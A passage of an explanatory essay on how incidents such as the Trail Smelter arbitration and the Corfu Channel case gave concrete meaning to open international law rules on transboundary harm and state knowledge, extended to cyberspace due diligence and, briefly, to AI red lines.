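# How landmark incidents fix the meaning of international rules on new technologies

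## How one incident can settle what an open rule means

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. States make these rules themselves, by signing agreements and by behaving in ways that other states come to treat as obligatory. Many of the rules depend on a word such as "harm", "force" or "knowingly" that has no agreed measure when states adopt the rule. Such a rule is an open norm. Lawyers often find the missing measure by looking back to a particular event and to what governments, judges or experts wrote about it at the time. Anchoring is the process by which the facts of one incident, or the words people wrote about it, become the reference point for what a rule means.

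Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem. An AI red line is a behaviour or use of an AI system that states agree must never occur. For example, a red line might forbid any AI system from breaking into a computer network without permission, but this would leave open whose permission counts and what amounts to breaking in.

### Where the rules come from

Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague that hears cases between states, contains the usual list of sources of international law. The list begins with treaties, which are written agreements that bind the states that join them and, as a rule, nobody else. An incident doesn't change a treaty's text, but it can change how the text is understood. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the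 words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose, and also takes account of how the parties have since applied the treaty, where that conduct shows that they agree on its meaning. An incident can lead to such conduct when two states settle a dispute over a clause and the other parties then act as though the interpretation in the settlement were correct.

Customary international law is unwritten. It arises from general state practice that states accept as law. This acceptance, called *opinio juris*, means that a state acts, or refrains from acting, because it believes the law requires or permits this. Practice without that belief is only habit. For example, governments almost always roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but nobody thinks the law requires it. Evidence of *opinio juris* is scattered through diplomatic notes, votes, statutes, military manuals and protests.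 Silence can also count as consent if a state knew of the conduct and should have objected.

How fast customary international law can form has long been disputed. In *Customary International Law as a Dynamic Process*, Lepard (2022) compares the traditional view of custom to an ocean liner, which is slow to reach cruising speed and hard to turn. Traditionalists also think there are good reasons why custom should be difficult to create and change. Lepard contrasts their view with many newer theories, which hold that a consistent practice can arise very quickly. The ICJ took an intermediate position in the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, which concerned the division of the seabed. It held that a short period need not prevent a new customary rule from forming, but that practice within that period must have been extensive and virtually uniform, and must include the states whose interests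 the rule specially affects.

If that test is right, one event can hardly create a customary rule by itself, because one event is not extensive practice. But it can set a standard for applying a rule that states already accept in general terms, or supply a phrase that states adopt in their later practice.

Article 38(1) leaves out soft law, a large body of declarations, guidelines and manuals that diplomats use every day. These texts guide conduct without binding states. Their influence comes largely through their wording, because negotiators who need a definition often take one from a non-binding text. If enough states follow such a text and come to regard it as legally required, it becomes customary law.

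### Why drafters leave words open

Drafters often leave a key word undefined because they disagree, and seldom through carelessness. A vague word lets each government sign with its own reading in mind, whereas an exact figure would have forced them to argue openly and might have ended the talks. Drafters may also be unable to foresee what the rule will have to cover. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in the 1950s. A rule that bars vehicles from a park plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out roller skates or a child's toy car. Drafters cannot list every such case in advance, least of all for a technology that nobody has built yet.

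The rules on war show how long a word can stay open. The UN Charter of 1945 forbids the use of "force" between states and preserves a right of self-defence against an "armed attack", and it defines neither term. In 1986, ruling on a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States, the ICJ asserted that there was general agreement on what an armed attack is. Ruys, Corten and Hofer (2018), in *The Jus Contra Bellum and the Power of Precedent*, call that assertion bold. They describe fierce disagreement over how to interpret and apply these rules, among scholars and, more importantly, among states. (*Jus contra bellum* means the law against war. Their essay introduces a volume of sixty-five case studies of force used across borders, all but one of them later than 1945.)

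An incident helps because judging one case is easier than agreeing on a general definition. Governments that could never agree on how to define an armed attack may still agree that a particular event was one. They then build the definition by comparing later events with the agreed case and judging whether each is similar, worse or less serious. But the case's accidental features carry over along with its essential ones, and early choices make later departures less likely or more difficult, an effect known as path dependence.

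### Precedent that binds nobody

In an English or American court, a judge must normally follow what a higher court decided in an earlier case on the same point. International courts have no such rule. Under Article 59 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, a decision binds only the parties, and only in that case. Article 38(1)(d) lists judicial decisions among the sources of law, subject to Article 59, but gives them the same status as the writings of leading scholars. Both are a "subsidiary means" of determining what the law is, so a judgment is evidence of a rule but does not create one.

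In practice, the ICJ usually follows its earlier decisions. In 2008, in a dispute between Croatia and Serbia, it said that those decisions were in no way binding on it, but that it would not depart from settled case law without very particular reasons. But this is one court's policy, and the court can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. Most disputes between states never come before a judge. How far a decision reaches beyond the two states that argued it therefore depends on who repeats it, whether that is another tribunal, a foreign ministry, a drafting committee or a textbook writer. An incident that no court has considered can gain wider influence only through such repetition.

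Ruys and colleagues use "precedent" in this wider sense, to mean what states did and how other states responded. They call reliance on such precedents unavoidable, and credit it with making the rules on the use of force more consistent and their scope clearer. But they also note that scholars and states have read the same event in completely different ways. Some readings depart substantially from the arguments the intervening state itself made, or from what most governments thought at the time. One cause is that some lawyers count only what states do and ignore what they say. Another is ignorance of the facts and of who claimed what.

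Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Erik Voeten use rational choice theory, which explains conduct by what each actor stands to gain, to account for why a powerful government would care what precedent it sets. According to *Translation of Common Sense*, a critical response to them, part of their case is that even great powers take precedent seriously in their calculations, and that it makes sense for states to use customary law to send signals to one another. The response objects that traditional international lawyers already believed this, as professional common sense and ideology rather than as a scientific finding. This objection is more about the argument's novelty and proof than its truth. A government that breaks a rule gives its rivals an argument they can use later, and legal advisers know this, but it is much harder to show how often this knowledge changes a decision.

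### The law that counts

*International Incidents* (Reisman and Willard, 1988) argues that many effective standards of international conduct come far less from court rulings, statutes or treaties than from what turns out to be acceptable in international incidents. The book grew out of papers from a Yale seminar that began writing up examples in spring 1984. That year W. Michael Reisman of Yale Law School also published an article with nearly the same title as the seminar, *The Incident as a Decisional Unit in International Law*. The book's cases include the Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands, foreign submarines in Swedish waters and the bombing of Harrods, a London department store. The publisher's summary calls the volume a first, experimental effort.

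Reisman uses "incident" narrowly, to mean an open conflict between two or more international actors that other important actors also see as a conflict, and that ends without a judge deciding it. Most important, the way it ends must give some indication of what behaviour the people with effective power regard as acceptable.

Suppose a state commits an act that a treaty forbids, and other governments protest for a week, recall an ambassador for a month, and then resume business. A lawyer who reads only the treaty will report that the act is illegal, but a foreign ministry adviser who watched the response will report that a state that commits the act can expect to have an ambassador recalled for a month, and will plan accordingly. Reisman and Willard call what the adviser learned the "law that counts."

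The main objection is that this describes power and calls it law. In practice, the governments whose acceptance decides the matter are those strong enough for their displeasure to hurt, and they react when it suits them. Boyle (1989), in a review of *International Incidents*, reprinted in a footnote the passage from Thucydides in which Athenian envoys tell the people of a small island that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The British international lawyer Derek Bowett had already expressed doubts in a 1987 reply whose title asked whether the study of incidents was a new genre or a new delusion. Klabbers (2015), in *Whatever Happened to Gramsci?*, an essay on approaches to international law that were launched with fanfare and then faded, finds only faint traces of the study of incidents in later work.

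The selection of incidents makes the problem worse. Ruys and colleagues observe that scholars and states have tended to draw the limits of lawful force from interventions by a small number of western states, above all the United States. Their own volume deliberately includes operations that met with hardly any international reaction. Anyone who learned the rules only from the famous cases would learn mostly what the United States did and how others responded. More orthodox methods can also draw on few states. When the ICJ ruled in 2012 on whether Italian courts could hear claims against Germany for wartime crimes, its survey of state practice was unusually full, yet it used legislation from only ten states and court decisions from about a dozen.

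A sharper difficulty is deciding what a tolerated breach proves. In the Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ reasoned that a state which appears to break a rule, but defends itself by appealing to an exception within that rule, confirms the rule. If an invader claims self-defence and nobody punishes it, Reisman and Willard's approach suggests that the working rule has loosened. On the ICJ's reasoning, the invader's excuse has left the ban on force as strong as before, or stronger. The two approaches differ on whether states' actions or their words count for more.

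A more recent dispute is similar. Hakimi argues in *Making Sense of Customary International Law* that custom works tolerably well in daily use and that the confusion comes from most lawyers' "rulebook conception" of it. *The Stubborn Tenacity of Secondary Rules* (2020), a reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects that her supposedly sociological account bears no resemblance to how states and international courts actually treat custom. If the reply is right, an incident must meet the ordinary tests of general practice and *opinio juris* before it has any weight in custom.

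The objection from power refutes the claim that whatever powerful governments tolerate is law. Reactions to incidents are still often the best evidence of what a vague rule means to those who apply it, provided one also asks who reacted and who kept quiet. The evidence is much stronger if governments with nothing to gain from the wording that came out of an incident later use it themselves.

### Four questions and seven routes

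Every chapter in the volume edited by Ruys and colleagues follows the same template: the facts and their political setting, the parties' legal arguments and the reactions of others, the legality of the operation, and its wider effect, if any, as a precedent. Four questions are enough to decide the narrower issue of whether an incident fixed the meaning of an open rule.

1. What was open before? If states had already agreed on a measure, the incident only applied it, however famous the case became. A good answer names the word that lacked a measure.
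2. Which facts mattered? Every event has hundreds of features, and later lawyers rely on a handful. Those few decide which future events will look similar enough for the rule to reach them.
3. What words came out? Outrage alone leaves nothing to apply. Somebody has to write a sentence that a stranger to the event could use, whether in a judgment, a letter or a treaty article.
4. Who used those words later? Scholars' footnotes count for something, and courts and governments that rely on the words when real interests are at stake count for far more. It also matters how soon they did so, and whether they changed the meaning along the way.

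The fourth question is the easiest to skip and the one on which most claims of influence depend, given that no precedent binds.

Incidents have made open rules more specific in at least seven ways, which differ in who writes the resulting text and whether it binds anyone. A single incident may do this in more than one way.

- A tribunal's award: judges or arbitrators decide a dispute between two states, and others borrow the test they used.
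- Diplomatic letters: two governments argue over an event in writing, and later governments quote a phrase from the correspondence as the rule.
- Silence: states that could have protested against something new let it pass.
- A treaty written after a disaster: the event pushes a neglected problem to the top of the agenda, and governments negotiate a binding text with that event in mind.
- A claim under an existing treaty: the rule is already in force, and an injured state becomes the first to demand something under it.
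- An expert manual: specialists with no power to bind anyone write down how they think existing law applies to a new kind of event.
- Professional condemnation: the members of a scientific or technical field reject what one of their own has done, and lawmakers may or may not follow.

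## Trail Smelter and harm across borders

Under the no-harm rule, a state must not let activities on its territory do more than a certain amount of damage in another state. Lawyers usually trace the rule to an arbitration between the United States and Canada, which ended in 1941, over smoke from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In an arbitration, the two sides choose the judges and agree in advance to accept the result. Canada never disputed that states owe each other some duty of this kind, but no international court had settled how serious the harm had to be or how strong the injured state's proof had to be.

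### From a farmer's complaint to a treaty

Trail lies on the Columbia River, in a gorge about seven miles north of the border. In the mid-1920s the company that ran the smelter began treating sulphur-rich ore and released the waste gas through a 409-foot stack. As Murray explains in *The Trail Smelter Case* (1972), the stack carried the fumes clear of the town, and the mountains on either side channelled them south into Stevens County, Washington State. The smelter released about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 and about 9,000 in 1926. Each ton of sulphur forms two tons of sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages crops and trees.

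Anyone who wanted to put a price on the smoke damage would have to separate it from the valley's other misfortunes. The American town of Northport had lost its own smelter in 1921, and during a drought in the late 1920s a forest fire destroyed nearly all the commercial timber in the area.

A farmer named J. H. Stroh complained to the company in 1926. The company offered to buy damaged farms, but Washington's law barred foreign companies from owning land there. The farmers couldn't sue either. According to van de Kerkhof's *The Trail Smelter Case Re-examined* (2011), a Washington court had no power to make a Canadian company appear before it, and a Canadian court could not have heard the claim. An old English rule kept Canadian courts from hearing suits over damage to foreign land. McCaffrey, in *Of paradoxes, precedents, and progeny* (2006), thinks there would have been no arbitration without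 such a rule. The farmers turned to their congressmen, and in 1927 the US government took up the case. It had reason to be cautious, because there were similar American activities around Detroit, Buffalo and Niagara Falls.

In 1928 the two governments referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a standing body that dealt with problems along their border. Its *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) put all damage up to January 1, 1932 at $350,000, roughly a third of what the claimants wanted. It also recommended that the company reduce its fumes until they did no damage in the United States. For this recommendation, it defined "damage" as whatever the two governments "may deem appreciable" and excluded occasional harm from unusual weather.

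The report was not binding, and the US government rejected that definition. The company did build plants to turn the waste gas into sulphuric acid. Emissions fell to 3,400 tons of sulphur a month in 1932, partly because of the Depression, and then rose again. In February 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing.

The two governments signed a convention at Ottawa in April 1935. In Article I, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 for damage before 1932. The convention also set up a tribunal of an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman, and gave it four questions. Had the smelter caused damage since the start of 1932 and, if so, what should be paid for it? Should the smelter refrain from causing damage in future, and to what extent? What controls should it adopt? What compensation, if any, should follow from the answers to the second and third questions? The governments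 did not ask whether Canada had broken international law.

### The two awards

The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4% of the claim, with $16,000 for timberland and the rest for farms and other land. Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case* (1952), which reproduces the convention and both awards, gives the tribunal's reasons for rejecting the other claims. The tribunal found no proof that the fumes had hurt livestock or town property, and it thought the losses of local businesses were too indirect to count. The United States had also claimed the cost of its own investigations as part of a "violation of sovereignty". The tribunal refused this claim and said it did not need to decide whether Canada had violated American sovereignty under international law apart from the convention.

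The tribunal said it knew too little to decide the smelter's future. The governments gave it until the end of 1940, and it used the time to run an experiment. Two scientists directed the work, using balloons and aeroplanes to measure the smelter's gas. They found that the gas collected high above the valley on calm nights, then sank when the morning sun warmed the ground.

The final award, of March 11, 1941, found that the smelter had caused no damage between October 1937 and October 1940. It also set permanent controls, with hourly limits on sulphur that depended on the season, the wind and how well the air was mixing. An automatic recorder stood at Columbia Gardens, about halfway to the border. If, for example, it showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut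 its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour. If the air was hardly mixing, it had to stop them completely. After 1942 either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, a panel of scientists would decide.

Even if the smelter obeyed the limits, compensation would be due for any damage it caused, although only once the two governments had arranged how to settle such claims. The smelter therefore had to avoid causing damage, and careful operation was no defence.

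### Law borrowed from American states

Article IV of the convention required the tribunal to apply the law and practice of the United States on similar questions "as well as international law and practice". The tribunal did not have to choose between them, because it found that American law was more definite but agreed with the general rules of international law. It had plenty of authority for the general duty, and quoted a 1928 book by the American lawyer Clyde Eagleton, who wrote that a state must always protect other states from injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. The tribunal observed that the difficulty was deciding what counts as an injurious act.

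The three judges knew of no international tribunal that had decided a case on air or water pollution, so they turned to decisions of the US Supreme Court, which hears disputes between American states. In 1906 that court had refused to stop Illinois from sending sewage towards Missouri, saying that it would intervene only in a case "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved". In 1921 it turned down New York's complaint about pollution from New Jersey, saying that the threatened harm must be of serious magnitude and the evidence "clear and convincing". In the closest precedent, Georgia's suit in 1907 against copper smelters in Tennessee, the court thought it reasonable for a state to demand that nobody beyond its control pollute its air on a great scale with sulphurous gas.

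The 1941 formula combines these decisions. Under both international and American law, no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's territory or to property or people there, "when the case is of serious consequence" and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

The formula extends to private companies because it covers a state letting others use its territory. The Canadian government did not own the smelter, but it had a duty to ensure that the smelter operated as international law required. This part of the formula has the widest reach, since most pollution comes from private business.

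The phrase "by fumes" is much narrower. The United States had also alleged that the smelter dumped slag in the Columbia River, but it produced no evidence on which the tribunal could base a finding, so the award doesn't cover river pollution. The award also protects only the territory of other states and what is in it, not the high seas. The tribunal measured harm in money, mostly by the fall in the value of land or of its use, so it valued a damaged forest by what it was worth to its owner.

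The Trail formula does not quantify "serious consequence". The phrase derives from "serious magnitude", which the Supreme Court had used as a test for when it would take the drastic step of ordering one state to stop doing something at another's request. The tribunal made this test for judicial intervention part of the definition of what a state has no right to do. It defended the borrowing on the ground that its own power over Canada was just as extraordinary as the Supreme Court's power over New Jersey.

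In American law, "clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. But the tribunal was less strict about the size of the loss. Once the United States had proved damage, the tribunal accepted an approximate figure based on reasonable inference.

The tribunal's order to the smelter was stricter than its general formula. It required the smelter to refrain from causing "any damage through fumes" in Washington, and defined damage as whatever one private person could recover from another in an American court. A farmer with a modest loss might meet that test without having a case "of serious consequence". The award therefore set two thresholds, a high one for states in general and a lower one for this smelter, which applied only while conditions in the valley stayed as they were.

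Both governments had reasons to want a high general threshold. The tribunal said that an American company might injure Canadian interests, and that neither country would gain if farmers' claims held back industry or industry oppressed farmers.

### How weak a precedent is it?

Rubin (2006), in *Pollution by Analogy*, argues that heavy reliance on a single precedent "breeds overstatement". His example is the second *Restatement*, a well-known American summary of foreign relations law, which cites *Trail Smelter* to show that Canada was responsible under international law for polluting American air. Rubin says this was not the basis of Canada's liability.

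The awards support his objection on compensation. Canada had agreed by treaty to pay for damage done before 1932, and in 1938 the tribunal wrote that Canada had assumed responsibility "by the Convention". His objection is less convincing on the smelter's future operation. In 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, and said that Canada's duty to control it existed "apart from the undertakings in the Convention". That is a statement of general law, even if the tribunal could have answered its four questions without it.

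However, Canada did not contest the legal principle, and a principle that no party has disputed is weaker authority than one that was argued and upheld. *Trail Smelter's (Semi) Precautionary Legacy* (Bratspies, 2006) reports the view that the award has less force because the parties did not contest the harm before the tribunal. This is only partly right, since Canada disputed the amount of the later damage and mostly won. McCaffrey adds that the United States, which won the case, has since been equivocal about the legal status of the principle it won on.

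Other contributors to the volume of essays that Bratspies edited with Russell Miller are at least as critical. Jaye Ellis called her chapter *Has International Law Outgrown Trail Smelter?* John Knox used his subtitle to complain of the wrong tribunal, the wrong parties and the wrong law. Van de Kerkhof calls Trail Smelter the only time states have used such a procedure to settle a private dispute over international environmental damage.

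Bratspies writes that the Trail Smelter principles have become customary international law. On this view, later repetition made the principle law, whatever its standing in 1941. This is the stronger argument, since the award itself bound only Canada and the United States. But it makes the content of the rule depend on what people repeated, and they did not repeat the whole formula. When Bratspies quotes it, she replaces "by fumes" with "environmental" in brackets and stops before "serious consequence". Van de Kerkhof's quotation omits "by fumes" without marking the omission.

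### What later texts kept and dropped

Governments had made similar cuts to the Trail Smelter rule long before. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm adopted a declaration on the environment. Its Principle 21 recognises each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources and its responsibility to ensure that activities within its "jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. This wording omits the tribunal's reference to fumes, its standard of proof and the word "serious", and extends the rule to areas such as the high seas. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration of 1992 nearly repeats it, adding only a mention of states' developmental policies.

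Both declarations were soft law. But in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that the general obligation to respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control was now part of international law. That opinion is a stronger reply to the critics than scholars' citations are.

Neither declaration says how much damage is too much. Read literally, Principle 21 forbids any damage, but no industrial country behaves as if it did. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law, restored a threshold in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. The state where a hazardous activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent "significant" harm, or at least to minimise the risk of it. The Commission explained in its commentary that "significant" means more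 than detectable but need not reach the level of "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real detrimental effect on, for example, health, property or farming, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards.

The "significant" threshold is lower than the "serious" one in the 1941 formula. It looks closer to the "appreciable" damage of the Joint Commission's report, which the US government had rejected because it thought even that definition allowed too much smoke. But neither "significant" nor "serious" specifies an amount of damage. The only exact figures in the Trail case were the limits on sulphur, which applied only to that smelter.

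The type of duty changed too. The Commission's articles impose a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps against harm, so harm alone does not prove a breach. The ICJ took the same approach in *Pulp Mills* (2010), in which Argentina complained about a Uruguayan mill on the river between the two countries. It held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. As the origin of this duty, it quoted its own 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, on what a state must not knowingly allow on its territory, rather than the Trail award. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and consult Argentina, but that Argentina had not shown a lack of due diligence in preventing pollution. Under the stricter order that applied to the Trail smelter, proof of damage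 would have been enough.

The ICJ extended the rule furthest in its advisory opinion on climate change of July 23, 2025. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) reports that the judges unanimously found that states' obligations include preventing significant harm to the environment. The court rejected the argument of some high-emitting countries that the climate treaties took precedence in defining what states must do, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). The duties also exist in customary law, so a state cannot escape them by staying out of a treaty or leaving one.

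The opinion differs from the Trail case in two ways. First, it addresses how states regulate private companies. *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, stresses the court's conclusion that a state may breach its obligations by regulating private actors inadequately. This builds on the 1941 wording about letting others use territory, but the fault now lies in the poor regulation. Second, more states may complain. In 1941 the duty ran between two neighbours. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes the court's holding that states owe the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*) a duty to prevent significant transboundary harm to the climate. A state can therefore object to a breach even if it has not suffered special damage itself.

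An advisory opinion does not bind states, although governments and national courts take it seriously as a statement of the law. Causation is also much harder to prove than it was at Trail, where the gas could be tracked with recorders from one smelter down one valley. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in the same atmosphere. The court accepted that this makes it harder to link one state's emissions to a particular loss, but said it is not impossible. It left each state's responsibility to be decided case by case.

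## Corfu Channel and what a state must know

In the Trail case, everyone knew where the smoke came from, but governments are often unaware of what private groups or foreign agents do on their territory. A duty to prevent harm to other states therefore raises the question of whether ignorance is an excuse. The ICJ took up this question in its first case, which concerned sea mines off the coast of Albania.

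The Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the mainland, and its northern part runs close to the Albanian shore. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice described how an Albanian battery fired on two British cruisers there on May 15, 1946. Albania insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to pass. Britain replied that ships may pass peacefully through any strait that international shipping uses. In September the Admiralty asked its Mediterranean commander whether he had sent ships through lately, because London wanted to know if the Albanians had "learnt to behave themselves".

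On October 22 two cruisers and two destroyers sailed north from Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine outside the Bay of Saranda. The other destroyer, *Volage*, took her in tow and hit another mine, but got her back to Corfu. The explosions killed 44 British sailors and injured 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). Three weeks later the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and cut 22 moored mines. The navy had swept the same water in 1944 and checked it in early 1945, so somebody must have laid the mines after that.

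### How the court inferred knowledge

Britain never proved who laid the mines. It hardly pressed its claim that Albania had laid them itself, since Albania had no navy. It argued harder that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and called a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had watched crews load mines. The ICJ found this evidence too weak for such a serious charge. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

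The judges first held that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself show that it "necessarily knew, or ought to have known" of an unlawful act there. Control does not shift the burden of proof either, so Albania did not have to prove its ignorance. But a state where such an act occurs may have to explain itself, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing.

A government's control over its territory also lets it shut other states out, so a victim can seldom obtain direct proof of what happened there. The court therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", and gave special weight to a series of facts that lead logically to one conclusion. But the inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt", which is about the level of certainty required in a criminal trial.

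Albania's close watch over the channel and its conduct after the explosions supported the inference that it knew about the minefield. Its forces had fired on British cruisers in May, and they fired on a UN relief agency's tug and barges a week after the explosions. An officer who had commanded the coastal defences just before October 22 testified that lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the British sweep, Albania sent the UN two telegrams protesting about the British ships but did not complain about the minefield, although anyone who laid it without Albania's consent would have seriously violated Albanian sovereignty. Albania also did not open an inquiry into the explosions, although Greece did so at once.

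The court also tested whether the lookouts could have missed the minelaying. Its naval experts estimated that the work took at least two hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. On the moonless night of January 28, 1949, the experts sent out a small motor ship, low in the water and blacked out. Observers at a lookout post heard its engine at 1,800 metres and sighted it at 570. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

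Like the losing side in the Trail case, Albania did not dispute the underlying principle, and its lawyers conceded that the government would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn shipping. The court based the duty to warn on basic humanity, on free navigation at sea, and on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Governments have since mostly quoted the last of these.

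Albania's duty to warn the ships also depended on having time to do so. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania had time, because a lookout reported the British ships at about 1 p.m., almost two hours before the first explosion. It did nothing. The judges held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to the court's own summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). They found by 14 votes to 2 that the British passage on October 22 had not violated Albanian sovereignty, but unanimously that the November minesweeping had. A victim therefore may not enter another state's waters to gather its own proof, which makes inference more important.

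In *The Corfu Channel Case (Assessment of the Amount of Compensation)* (1949), which Albania did not attend, the court awarded Britain £843,947. Of this, £700,087 was for the *Saumarez*, £93,812 for the damage to the *Volage*, and £50,048 for pensions and other costs of the deaths and injuries. Experts had valued the *Saumarez* at £716,780, but the court could not award more than Britain had claimed. In March 1950 a minister told Parliament that the government would discuss payment with Albania "at an early date", according to Hansard (1950), the record of parliamentary debates. The two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

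### Actual and constructive knowledge

A state has actual knowledge of something if its officials knew of it, and constructive knowledge if they did not know but should have. The two are easy to confuse because the same circumstances, such as a clear view and an alert lookout, can support either conclusion. In Corfu Channel (1949), the ICJ inferred that Albania had actual knowledge. It mentioned what a state "ought to have known" only when it refused to presume knowledge from control of territory and waters alone.

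Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from that refusal. The judges mentioned what a state ought to have known, which was unnecessary if only actual knowledge counted, so perhaps constructive knowledge would be enough if there were better evidence of it than mere control. But they did not have to decide this, and the duty they stated includes the word "knowingly". The more cautious reading is that the judgment left the question open, and that anyone who wants constructive knowledge in the rule needs later authority. There is some from 2007, when the ICJ accepted, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, that a state may breach its duty to prevent genocide if it should normally have been aware of a serious danger. However, that duty comes from a treaty on one exceptionally grave crime, so the same test does not necessarily apply everywhere.

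### From a strait to computer networks

The 1949 duty is attractive to governments that suffer cyberattacks because the victim does not have to identify the attacker. The court held Albania responsible without finding out who laid the mines. Attribution, which in law means treating conduct as a state's own, is often impossible to prove online, but a victim may still be able to show that a state knew of an attack from its territory and did nothing.

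In a United Nations (2015) report, a group of government experts adapted the duty to information and communications technologies (ICTs). Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" to commit wrongful acts with ICTs. *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces this norm to the due diligence principle. But the experts replaced the court's "obligation" with "should" and called the norm voluntary and non-binding. They also wrote of "internationally wrongful acts", which strictly speaking only states can commit, although criminals carry out many attacks. In the report's passage on existing law, they wrote that states "must not" use proxies for such acts, but only that states "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors don't commit them from their territory.

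The General Assembly called on states to be guided by the report, which made the norm widely backed soft law. UNIDIR (2026) still describes the 2015 norms as voluntary.

In 2021 a United Nations report by another expert group explained what the norm involves. If a state is aware of a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory, or another state notifies it of one in good faith, it should take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and deal with the problem. It should also acknowledge the notice, which does not mean that it accepts the accusation. The report did not expect states to monitor all ICT activity on their territory, and it said that an attack's origin there does not by itself make the state responsible. The ICJ had likewise held in 1949 that control of territory does not by itself make a state responsible for wrongful acts there. The 2021 report added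 notice, which lets a victim inform the other state of the act instead of having to prove that it already knew.

In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), independent experts set out how they think existing law applies to cyber operations, and they treat the duty as binding. Rule 6, quoted in Dias and Coco's *Cyber due diligence in international law*, requires due diligence against operations that "affect the rights of, and produce serious adverse consequences for, other states". The rule covers a state's territory and any cyber infrastructure under its government's control. It is narrower than the 1949 duty because it requires serious consequences, though these need not amount to a use of force. The rule omits the word "knowingly" because the experts dealt with knowledge in their commentary.

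Dias and Coco observe that the manual and the UN norm at first seem irreconcilable, and that critics have challenged both. They think the argument over legal status has led people to take all-or-nothing positions. Japan's government, which accepts a binding duty, sponsored their research.

### What governments accept

Ireland calls due diligence a primary rule of international law, so a state that breaches it is legally responsible. Denmark also accepts a binding duty, but only where the harm is significant, and it expects the details to develop further. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* treats due diligence as an obligation in its own right, but acknowledges that states still disagree about its status and content.

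CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects these and other official positions from 2019 to 2024. The main ones compare as follows.

| Governments | Status of the duty in cyberspace | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| African Union, Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland | Binding | Knew or should have known |
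| Ireland | Binding | Constructive knowledge can be enough if the evidence for it is adequate |
| Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan | Binding | "Knowingly", with no stated view on constructive knowledge |
| New Zealand | Not settled | Actual knowledge only, if the duty is binding at all |
| Canada | An expectation that may or may not be law | Knowledge, judged in light of the state's technical capacity |
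| Israel, United Kingdom | Voluntary | No stated view |
| United States | Has not identified practice that would support a general obligation | Notice of the harmful activity |

China's position is hard to place in the table. It says no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for ICT activities that undermine "national security or interests", a phrase that could cover speech as well as hacking.

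The group of states that consider the duty binding is larger, especially since the African Union represents 55 states. But CCDCOE, which itself assumes that the duty is binding, is generous in its count. It includes Australia, which said only that a state that is aware of an attack and able to stop it "should take reasonable steps".

States mainly disagree over whether cyberspace needs its own rule. Britain argues that, because states have called norm 13(c) non-binding, there isn't yet enough practice to establish a customary rule specific to cyberspace. Israel sees emergency response teams cooperating voluntarily, but not out of a sense of legal duty. If a separate rule is necessary, these objections are persuasive, because so little practice would not meet the ICJ's test for new custom. Costa Rica responds that the existing obligation applies online too. This is the better argument for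 a binding duty, because the ICJ in 1949 tied the obligation to territory, not to ships or mines. The United States, however, doubts that due diligence is a general obligation at all.

### A botnet on rented servers

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that take orders from control servers. Suppose a criminal gang in state C rents control servers from a private company in state A, and on Monday uses them to shut down hospitals in state B. A's government has no part in the attack and knows nothing about it. On Thursday B sends A the servers' addresses, with credible evidence, and asks A to disconnect the servers. A ignores the request, and the attack continues for two weeks.

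The ICJ rejected the view that control of territory is enough to make a state responsible, and none of the governments in the table defends it. Under that view, A would be responsible from Monday.

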